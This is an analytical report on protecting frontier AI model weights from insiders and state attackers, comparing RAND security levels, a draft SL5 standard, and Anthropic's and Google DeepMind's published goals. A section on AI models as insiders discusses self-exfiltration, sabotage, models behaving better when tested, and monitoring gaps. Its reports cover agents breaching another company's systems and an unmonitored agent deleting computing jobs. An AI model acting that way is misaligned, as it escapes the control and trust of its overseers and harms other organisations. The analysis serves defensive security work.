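Those 30 employees can reasonably object that an investigator may read their messages, trace their movements and ask about their finances, and that their managers may remember the suspicion after the investigation clears them. Employees may also stop using company systems for frank discussion. A developer can limit the intrusion by monitoring the weights closely and employees' lives as little as possible. This approach is better suited to protecting weights than to protecting know-how.

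Nationality is a very poor way to identify thieves, although some companies may conclude from the case of Ding, a Chinese national, that they should hire fewer Chinese engineers. Almost everyone excluded by such a rule would be honest, and the rule would miss people of other nationalities who steal because they need money or have a grievance. A state that wants an insider can recruit a citizen of the developer's own country. A company with this rule would also lose many good researchers and could face discrimination claims.

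The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Rights groups criticised the prosecutions, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Chinese-born employees who expect suspicion may be less willing to report a threat from Beijing, and the developer needs those reports to learn about coercion. Applying the same vetting rules to everyone with access to the weights would be fairer than singling out Chinese-born employees, and would probably catch more threats.

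Controls on insiders can also silence whistleblowers, because someone who gathers evidence of wrongdoing may look much like a thief. Both copy internal documents, open files outside their usual work and contact outsiders. A company that wants to punish a critic can say it was protecting its secrets.

Even employees who only complain internally may fear for their jobs. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a 2026 lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, who alleges that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about Grok's safety. He says it fired him just before he was due to present his findings to colleagues. Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had commented when the article appeared.

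In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation that added ways to report breaches of the company's safety policy and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Such a channel also helps security, since employees who can raise concerns internally have less reason to take documents outside the company. But because the company runs the channel, an employee who thinks the leadership is responsible for a breach needs a regulator or another outside body. The monitoring rules should make clear that contacting one isn't theft.

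### AI models as insiders

AI developers increasingly use their own models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that writes and tests code needs access to files, accounts and computers, much as an engineer does. The EU Code counts self-exfiltration and sabotage by a model among insider threats. The SL5 Standard, a proposed set of requirements for RAND's top security level, names the threat from models but leaves specific measures for later. Anthropic's ASL-3 list contained only people and organisations.

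A model doesn't automatically have access to its own weights. The weights are on the servers that run the model, and a model working as an agent usually sends commands and receives results somewhere else. Whether the agent could copy the weights depends on its accounts and permissions. Like a person, it can have no access, access on request or standing access, and a developer in a hurry may give it more than it needs.

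Motive is harder to apply to a model. An agent can do damage because it misunderstood an instruction, much like a careless employee. An outsider can turn an agent against its developer by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. Someone who poisons the training data may be able to plant a harmful tendency before the model is finished. A model may also be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers disagree about how likely misalignment is to cause serious harm, but a security team can limit what an agent can access without settling that debate.

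Anthropic deals with some of this danger outside its security standard. Its earlier policy required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals in any model that could automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Even a thorough report can leave a gap if the security team plans only for human attackers and assumes that the alignment researchers have dealt with the model.

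The controls for human insiders work differently on agents. A developer can test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, far more than it could vet a person, but a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than at work. Two-person approval fails if a copy of the same model gives the second approval, because both copies may make the same mistake. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, but a developer can shut it down at once and record everything it does without the objections that employees would raise. Thousands of agents produce more records than people can read, so the developer may have to use other models to check them.

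OpenAI says its own models carried out the Hugging Face breach. A security goal that listed only criminal groups, states and disloyal employees as attackers would therefore have missed it, even if the developer had defended perfectly against all three.

The victim was also another company. Security goals concern attacks on the developer, so a developer could fully meet a goal while its agents were breaking into someone else's systems. But agents that can do that may also be able to attack their developer from inside, where they start with more access. The probing seems to have begun about two months before OpenAI's announcement, so activity that someone might have noticed went on for a long time before the company explained it, as in Ding's case.

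To Hugging Face, the same agents were outsiders. Other developers may also have to face agents from outside, so a threat list needs one entry for the company's own models, which have whatever access it has given them, and another for other people's models, which have to break in. The entry for its own models is more useful if it describes the agent's access and what the agent might try to do. For example, the developer can test the claim that an agent that can edit research code will not be able to copy the weights out by telling a model to try.

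## Can a company withstand a state that targets it?

A frontier developer can limit what its staff and AI agents can access, but a state that wants the model can work around those limits through a chip supplier, a maintenance worker or an engineer's relatives, and it can keep trying for years. Most of the public evidence about such operations comes from outside AI. RAND collected many cases for its 2024 study. Some had stayed secret for decades, so the cases probably understate what the leading states can do now.

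### What a state can do that a gang can't

Criminals who buy a zero-day usually want to make money from it soon, but a state can keep dozens in reserve. RAND cites a 2017 study in which the typical zero-day went five years after its first discovery before anyone else found it. A leak that year suggested that the CIA had ways into iPhones and Android phones, the main desktop operating systems, and several makes of router and web browser. A developer that installs every update on the day it appears is still exposed to such flaws, because nobody has written an update that fixes them.

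A state can also tamper with equipment before its target buys it. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines' encryption. This let them read the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades, however well those countries guarded the machines.

A listener can sometimes work out what electronic equipment is processing without a wiretap, from the radio waves and sound it gives off or from changes in its power use. The CIA studied an Egyptian cipher machine in this way, then picked up its signals with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Such signals carry far too little information to reveal terabytes of weights. But an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who has the key can read an encrypted copy of the weights.

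Disconnecting computers from the internet gives only limited protection. The security firm ESET counted 17 malware frameworks that had reached isolated networks through USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that accidental connections to the outside occur about 300 times a year on the secret government networks that are checked for them.

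A state can bribe and threaten people, as gangs do, but it also controls borders, visas and prisons. US customs officers detained a NASA employee on his return from Chile and pressed him into letting them search his work phone. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly used several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. The attackers first had to break into five suppliers, and they used at least four zero-days.

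A government can order suppliers to cooperate, or make secret agreements with them that their customers may never find out about. At the extreme, it can send soldiers, though this is much harder for a foreign government. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, armed troops broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

### Routine operations and top-priority ones

States run most of their cyber operations on fairly modest budgets. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. If each had cost $10 million, RAND's ceiling for a routine state operation (OC4), the total would have been $2.3 billion. At $1 billion each, the ceiling for a top-priority operation (OC5), the total would have been $231 billion, more than any intelligence service could afford.

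A team on a routine operation mostly uses tools it already has, and it may turn to an easier target if the developer's defences are good. On a top-priority operation, as Stuxnet looks to have been, specialists study one organisation and build any tools they lack. Being better defended than its competitors does little to protect a company from attackers who specifically want its model.

A developer can't tell in advance whether a state will target it with a routine operation or a top-priority one, because the state decides how much it wants the model and can change its mind after an impressive release. A company that aims for SL4, the level meant to stop most routine state operations, is therefore betting that no leading state will make stealing its model a top priority.

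### State activity against AI developers

The most official accusation is about distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, partly through shared premium subscriptions and middlemen who hid where the requests came from. The link to the Chinese state is much weaker. The agencies write only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't necessarily mean the government ordered the campaigns. The companies also didn't need a state's special abilities, because they used the models through interfaces open to customers.

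Other cases are even weaker evidence that states target developers. The poisoned Axios library that reached an OpenAI system in March 2026 was reportedly linked to a North Korean group, but anyone could have downloaded it, so the attack doesn't show that North Korea was targeting OpenAI. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge found too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took Google's files.

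Anthropic's best-known accusation against China concerns the misuse of Claude to attack other organisations, not an attack on Anthropic itself. In November 2025, the company attributed a campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state group "with high confidence". Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution, and that the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

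None of these cases involved the theft of weights, and none clearly shows a state targeting a frontier developer's internal systems, although a successful operation might never become known.

### Has the highest level become achievable?

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, mainly because weights are hard to protect while the model is in use. A developer can store them on an isolated network but has to run them to serve customers. RAND recommended developing a device that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. It would be modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without releasing it.

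SL4 was closer, but also incomplete. One important measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, but it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that the industry wasn't on track to have SL5 available. She stressed that these were her own impressions. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works to make SL5 achievable, so she has a reason to emphasise how far developers are from it.

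Several of the RAND study's researchers reached a similar conclusion in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. They thought that if national security came to depend on such protection tomorrow, the United States would be years away from having it.

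The newest evidence is hard to weigh. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes Anthropic's response that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. Reviewers without access could easily have missed good defences, but Anthropic's response doesn't contradict the finding. RAND had expected the problem to take about five years to solve, so it would be surprising if either company had solved it in two.

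### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to close the gap. The SL5 Task Force published this first draft in March 2026, and consulted security staff from frontier developers, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

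The draft takes its definition of the attacker directly from OC5. Its main example of a target is a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that point, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the revenue it brings in from customers.

The draft also covers more than RAND did, including valuable research and software and the data that goes into and comes out of the protected models. It aims to keep these assets intact and available as well as secret, so it addresses both sabotage and theft.

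Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one entry requires access control vestibules, small lobbies with two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay repeats that text but specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can therefore see exactly what SL5 adds.

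The draft contains 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Protection against tampering while AI chips are designed and made |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Purchase contracts that specify the security features of AI chips |
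| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips that run only code with an approved digital signature |
| Access control | 4 | Two people's approval for sensitive operations on protected models |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Shielding that stops radio signals from leaving the building |
| Personnel security | 3 | New background checks every 13 months for the people with the most access |
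| Configuration management | 1 | A ban on all software near the weights except what the developer has approved |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat programme that monitors people more closely the more access they have |

A complete SL5 system needs many more controls than these. Thiergart and colleagues began with the ones that take years to put in place, which mostly concern buildings, hardware and staff. A chip maker has to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs didn't try to stop physical attacks.

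The protected network would have no connection to the internet. Inside it, the weights would be kept in even more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each within a single building. Anyone moving a large amount of data between enclaves would have to carry it on an encrypted storage device. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which developers may want to do.

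The draft is less specific where states may have their greatest advantage. Ten of the 43 controls do little more than refer to existing US guidance on supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. They also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but list as an open question whether that gives real assurance.

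### Two controls and the state techniques they answer

A state with a large stock of zero-days can break the software meant to detect theft. The draft addresses this with control SC-7(10), a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still works if attackers have taken over the software undetected.

The limit has to be very low, since these attackers can wait for years. Suppose a model is two terabytes and the developer wants stealing it to take at least five years. The enclave can release only about 12,700 bytes a second. At four bytes a token, that is roughly 3,200 tokens a second, enough for about 60 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A company could use this for internal research, especially if it removed the model's long working notes from each answer, but it couldn't serve millions of customers. The limit also works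 only if the weights are much larger than the useful output.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an excellent defence that needn't interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind, since a limit that a research team would hardly notice could shut down a public service.

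Control SC-29 deals with the Crypto AG problem, a supplier that secretly works for a state. On any protected link between two sites, the developer has to encrypt the traffic twice, with devices from two different manufacturers. A state that has weakened one device must still break the other's encryption. If there were a 1 in 20 chance that a state had compromised any given manufacturer, and the compromises were independent, the chance that it had compromised both would be 1 in 400. They may not be independent, though, if both companies buy the same component or answer to the same government.

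This solution doesn't work for AI chips, because the data has to be decrypted inside the chip, where a second chip can't protect it. Under the draft, chip makers should prevent tampering during design and manufacture, and developers should test a sample of the chips they receive. Sampling is a weak defence against a careful attacker. If a state altered ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tested 200 at random, the developer would have only about an 18% chance of testing an altered chip, and the test might not reveal the tampering.

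### What governments could contribute

IFP proposes a national "sprint" of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. It argues mainly that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

The largest item is a set of government-owned SL5 data centres, which private partners would help to run, much as they do at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. IFP estimates that these would cost tens of billions of dollars, the only cost figure it gives for its programme. It suggests starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. The prototypes could also hold a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous only after training.

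Several of the other proposals are for things that no company can buy:

- **Classified threat intelligence.** Spy agencies would report regularly on plans to steal or sabotage AI systems and speed up security clearances so that developers' staff could read the reports.
- **Simulated attacks by real state hackers.** The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and the credentials of insiders.
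- **Better vetting.** Government agencies would develop background checks for AI staff, which might require changes to employment law. The nuclear industry offers a precedent.

The simulated attacks might be the best value, because they would test a developer against methods that commercial testers don't have. Vetting staff is harder, because a company can check their answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, but they doubt that such vetting is enough against OC5. Thiergart had earlier called US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry, which also depends heavily on staff who aren't US citizens. She wants a new kind of check that foreign researchers can pass.

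Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security, and they ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important. Such a strategy aims to make states afraid to attack, rather than relying on defences to stop every attempt. But deterrence depends on noticing a theft and attributing it convincingly, and the public cases so far suggest that attribution is often uncertain.

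Government help has its own risks. US officials suspect that China-linked hackers breached several US agencies in 2026, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, though China denies it. If a developer gives such agencies a detailed description of its defences, a foreign state could steal it from the agencies instead of the developer. The Straits Times also reports that job cuts have depleted CISA, the cybersecurity agency to which IFP gives several important tasks.

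A developer also has to trust the government that helps it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that encryption devices certified by the NSA may be preferable if companies can get them, but RAND lists reports that the NSA planted a backdoor in a widely used random number generator. An American company that relies on NSA equipment might be much safer from China, but it probably can't claim to withstand every state.

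### Should state-proof security come before more capable models?

One side wants the defences in place before developers train models that a state would badly want, because the defences take years to build. Thiergart adds that defences would still matter if China caught up and rivals had nothing left to steal from each other. Once AI systems do most AI research, a short interruption could permanently cost a country its lead, so rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage each other's models.

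The most common objection is that such strict security would hinder research. Thiergart herself thinks that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would make AI companies intolerably unproductive, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed even about basic measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical.

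IFP and the SL5 Task Force reply that developers should create the option now and use it only when they need it. IFP argues that creating the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is fair for research into better security tools, but a shielded data centre costs money whether or not anyone turns on its strictest controls. The option also helps only if a company uses it in time. Companies with competitors close behind will be tempted to wait a little longer, and six months is a long time to leave a dangerous model exposed. An intruder who got in before the switch might also reach the new network through the files that staff move to it.

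Some of RAND's experts believed that no system can seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Even if they are right, strong defences can limit how often a state is able to attack. If a developer can stop all cheaper operations, the state has to use one of the few top-priority operations it can mount, which is expensive and risks exposure. Thiergart makes a similar point about raising attackers' costs. This is a good argument for strong security but a poor basis for a security goal, because promising to make attacks expensive is weaker than promising to withstand them.

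SL5 would also raise objections about secrecy and concentrated power, even if it were cheap and worked perfectly. If only a few dozen vetted people can see what a company's most powerful model is doing, few people can notice that its leaders are misusing it, and those few may be breaking the law if they speak out. If the government owned the data centres, officials would have physical control of the models. Small companies couldn't afford the buildings, so the work would go to a handful of firms with good political connections.

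Defenders of strong security can answer that theft also concentrates power in the hands of whoever steals the model. Some of the controls also restrain a company's leaders. If two people have to approve every sensitive operation on the weights, a chief executive can't secretly use the model alone, though two executives working together still could. Vetted outside inspectors could also work inside a secure building. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

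This answer depends on who chooses the inspectors and whether they can report what they find. The SL5 draft contains little on either point because it is a plan for keeping attackers out, and it leaves others to decide who should supervise the people inside. A government that pays for the buildings could make independent inspection a condition of funding, but the inspectors would also need the right to report on the government.

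## What do the developers' published goals say?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the developers with safety frameworks, write their security goals very differently. Google DeepMind ties RAND's security levels to capability thresholds. Anthropic names attackers in one document and lists planned improvements in another, and some of its promises depend on what its competitors do. Neither company promises to withstand attacks by a state that makes stealing its models a top priority.

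### Anthropic's current goal

Until February 2026, Anthropic stated its security goal in a few paragraphs of its policy, but readers now have to piece it together from three documents.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It introduced these protections in May 2025 and may change the details as long as the measures stay at least as robust. The promise does not specify which attackers the protections must withstand.

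In the second, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that those defences will keep meeting the 2025 standard of being "highly protected" against most attackers. But it adds that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting.

The third document, the company's Risk Report of August 2026, specifies the attackers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, an appendix says the ASL-3 protections are meant to defend against cybercriminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days are out of scope.

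Suppose a criminal gang stole Anthropic's model weights while every control was working as the company had described. Under the 2025 standard, the theft would have been evidence against Anthropic's claim to be highly protected from such gangs. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic could say that it had kept its promise to maintain its protections, and had only hoped that they would prevent such a theft.

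The Risk Reports make the arrangement somewhat stricter. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what each report describes, or to track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in the next report. It publishes a report every three to six months, so if it weakened a control in September, customers might not find out until February.

The reports also leave a gap, because they must cover every model the public can use, but an internal model only if it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. They can therefore omit an internal model whose only added risk is a greater ability to help with biological weapons, even though a thief could still steal it. In August, Anthropic did discuss an internal model that it calls Model 2, and it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend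 to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", so the model most worth stealing may be one that no customer has used.

### The goals side by side

The table separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Google DeepMind names few attackers directly, so most of its entries follow from the RAND level it cites.

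| Developer and type of model | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Insiders | RAND level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan: helps novices make chemical or biological weapons | Criminal groups, political hackers, corporate spies | States using novel chains of zero-days | Sophisticated insiders excluded | None | Commitment to keep the protections; hope that they stop most attackers |
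| Anthropic's own plan: replaces rare specialists in designing new weapons of this kind | None | None | Not specified | None | Commitment to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic's advice to the industry: same model | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Those bound by a credible safety regime | Not specified | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation |
| Anthropic's own plan: automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | The "world's best-resourced attackers", as a subject of research | None | Monitoring of people and AI systems | None | Public aims |
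| Anthropic's advice to the industry: same model | Everyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Those bound by a credible safety regime | All, up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind: greatly helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Well-resourced non-state outsiders | Targeted state operations, by implication | Covered | SL2 with additions ("2+") | Recommendation |
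| Google DeepMind: substantially speeds up AI progress | Criminal syndicates, by implication | Targeted state operations, by implication | Covered | SL3 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind: does the work of Google's AI research teams | Leading states' standard operations, by implication | States' top-priority operations, by implication | Covered | SL4 | Recommendation to the whole field |

Anthropic's promises get weaker as the models get more dangerous. It commits to particular protections for the least dangerous kind of model in the table, but for a model that could automate AI research, it only states its own aims and gives advice for everyone.

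The gap between Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry is widest for new biological and chemical weapons. It recommends roughly SL4, but its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as today's "to an expanded set of potential use cases". This mainly means its filters would catch more kinds of dangerous request. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them early. That work is useful, but neither it nor the broader filtering would make the weights harder to steal.

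For models that help novices, Anthropic asks more of itself than of the industry. It recommends only that other developers take precautions, such as central control of software updates and outside applications, against "opportunistic theft", while its own protections are also meant to stop organised criminals. But it also advises developers to make a strong argument that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous. A developer that took this advice seriously would need more than precautions against opportunists, because it would also have to stop gangs that might sell the model on.

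Anthropic's advice differs most from its practice on insiders. Its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, but it recommends that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access should be unable to cause a catastrophe using a model that automates AI research. Developers would have to restrict their most privileged engineers and their chief executives. They would also have to guard against misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, since an employee who can use the model freely at work has no need to steal it. This would probably require someone outside the chief executive's control to run the restrictions, and Anthropic doesn't say who that should be.

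### A list of attackers

The list in Anthropic's Risk Report is easy to understand. Customers can see that the company tries to stop industrial spies but doesn't claim to stop the most skilled attacks by foreign intelligence services. Readers can also compare one report with the next and, if a type of attacker is no longer listed, ask why.

Anthropic is open about which attackers its security goals exclude. According to rud.is, the company has said that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days. The admission about its own defences is credible because the company gains little from making it, but it presumably knows less about its competitors' defences.

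The company also expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computers from several providers whose security is uneven. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers too. And its defences against other kinds of abuse, such as checking customers' identities and obstructing distillation, make the legitimate routes to a model's abilities more difficult, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

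The appendix also lists ten controls. Some, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, were already part of the 2025 protections. Others protect cloud accounts. Staff with powerful accounts have to prove their identity again every hour, so an attacker who hijacks a session should soon lose it. The company's systems also reject sensitive commands from locations it hasn't approved.

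Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six. This probably keeps useful details from attackers, but a reader who sees "egress bandwidth limits" on the list can't tell whether the limits apply to every machine that holds the weights or only most of them.

The wording of the scope leaves several questions open:

- **Targeted attacks with familiar methods.** The 2025 standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. In the rud.is summary, the exclusion covers states with novel chains of zero-days. If that is the exact scope, a targeted state attack with ordinary methods is no longer clearly excluded.
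- **Groups on the old list.** The 2025 list also included terrorists, ordinary employees and states' untargeted campaigns, none of which the summary mentions. A summary can easily leave things out, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped them.
- **Use without theft.** The Risk Report describes what was probably the Mythos intrusion of April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic could reach the model for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out. A goal about stealing weights still doesn't cover this.

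### RAND levels tied to capabilities

Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels defined in RAND's study. If it recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, readers can look up which attackers SL3 should stop and which controls it normally needs. They can also see that the recommended level rises with the danger, from SL2+ to SL4, and argue about whether each level is high enough.

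"Security level 2+" is harder to look up because Google DeepMind added it to RAND's scale. RAND lists controls for SL2 and SL3 but not for a level between them. Two auditors could agree on everything in SL2 and still disagree about how much more protection against insiders SL2+ requires.

The recommendations also don't show how secure Google DeepMind's models are today. A reader would need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the company has reached the security level recommended for that threshold, and whether that level applies everywhere the weights are kept. The company may also accept security that only matches its competitors', which could be weaker than the framework recommends.

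A shared scale should at least make developers easy to compare. Both companies recommend SL4, or roughly that, for models that automate AI research, but they mean somewhat different models. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Anthropic has two tests, and a model has to meet only one of them:

1. The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
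2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

A model that did all the research at four times the staff's cost would meet Anthropic's first test, but Google DeepMind might not consider the two costs similar.

Anthropic's second test looks for a year that brings as much progress as two years did before. In its example, the computing power used and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double that rate would bring two successive ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

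In July 2026 the company decided that this test isn't met if the overall pace stays constant or slows, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the point where progress becomes self-reinforcing. That makes sense for judging how fast AI is changing, but it is a poor guide to what a thief would gain. If AI tools doubled a company's research output in the same year that a chip shortage halved it, the pace would be unchanged and the test wouldn't be met. But a government with plenty of chips could steal the model and get the full benefit.

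Google DeepMind's earlier threshold, at which it recommends SL3, may cover some of these cases. Anthropic has no equivalent, although it acknowledges that an earlier threshold with less demanding measures might be sensible.

### A list of improvements with no named attacker

The main security goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by 1 July 2027. These should make its models' weights and training much harder to compromise. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the basic systems its computers run on, because it is building its own data centres and renting more machines that it has to manage itself.

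A goal like this avoids arguments about who counts as an insider or a state. Many of the improvements will probably help against several kinds of attacker, including some that Anthropic has declared out of scope. The goal also has a deadline, unlike a promise to "maintain or improve" protections.

But the public can't see the list. Anthropic shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Outsiders will know in July 2027 whether Anthropic thinks it succeeded, but not how difficult the items were or which attackers they were meant to stop.

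"Strong majority" is also hard to reconcile with the company's reason for the goal, which is that security depends on the weakest link. If Anthropic completes 30 of 40 items on the list, most people would call that a strong majority, but an attacker needs only one of the other ten. The company presumably wants to avoid failing its goal over a minor item, but it could have named a few items that it must complete.

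Two of the roadmap's other projects address problems other than theft. One is inference verification, which means checking that an answer came from the model that was supposed to produce it. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also attaches digital signatures to the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already revealed one rare and harmless fault. These checks make it easier to detect sabotage, such as someone secretly replacing the model or changing its answers in transit, but they can't show whether an attacker tampered with the model during training.

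The other is an "eyes on everything" system, due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants complete central records of its critical AI development work, and wants to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The Risk Report suggests that the company is far from this goal. According to rud.is, one of its automatic monitors checked only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, and the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in that category. If an agent makes 100 suspicious requests and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it checks at least one is about 18%. In another case, an AI agent working outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff discovered the agent only because the jobs had vanished. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has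 no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic describes these targets as public goals that it will grade itself against, and says they aren't hard commitments. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it couldn't meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why the targets weren't in the policy itself and concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

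He was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but after the August edition he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld. The company's goals may be loose, but its reports give critics much more information than the goals alone would.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A conditional goal applies only if other developers meet some condition, usually that they are equally careful. Anthropic's original policy had no such condition. GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In Anthropic's current policy, the firmest promises about its most powerful models depend on what competitors are doing. These promises apply to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and they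 cover all catastrophic risk, including the risk from stolen weights.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
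| One competitor has a significantly better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and hasn't contained the risk | No specific promise to delay, though Anthropic remains free to pause |

The last row describes the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote its policy. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In July 2026 it wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

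The argument also applies to theft. If several frontier models are equally good, a thief has little reason to prefer one developer's model over another's. Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one over some period. If the attempts are independent, the state has about an 83% chance of stealing at least one. If a single developer spends heavily and cuts its risk to 3%, that chance falls only to 77%. If all five do the same, it falls to 14%.

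| Developers that cut their risk from 30% to 3% | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| One | 77% |
| All five | 14% |

The benefit of one developer's effort could be even smaller, because a state that fails against that developer can put more time into attacking the other four. A careful company may therefore spend a lot of money and slow its own research while reducing the total danger very little. Such a company can reasonably want its competitors to make the same effort.

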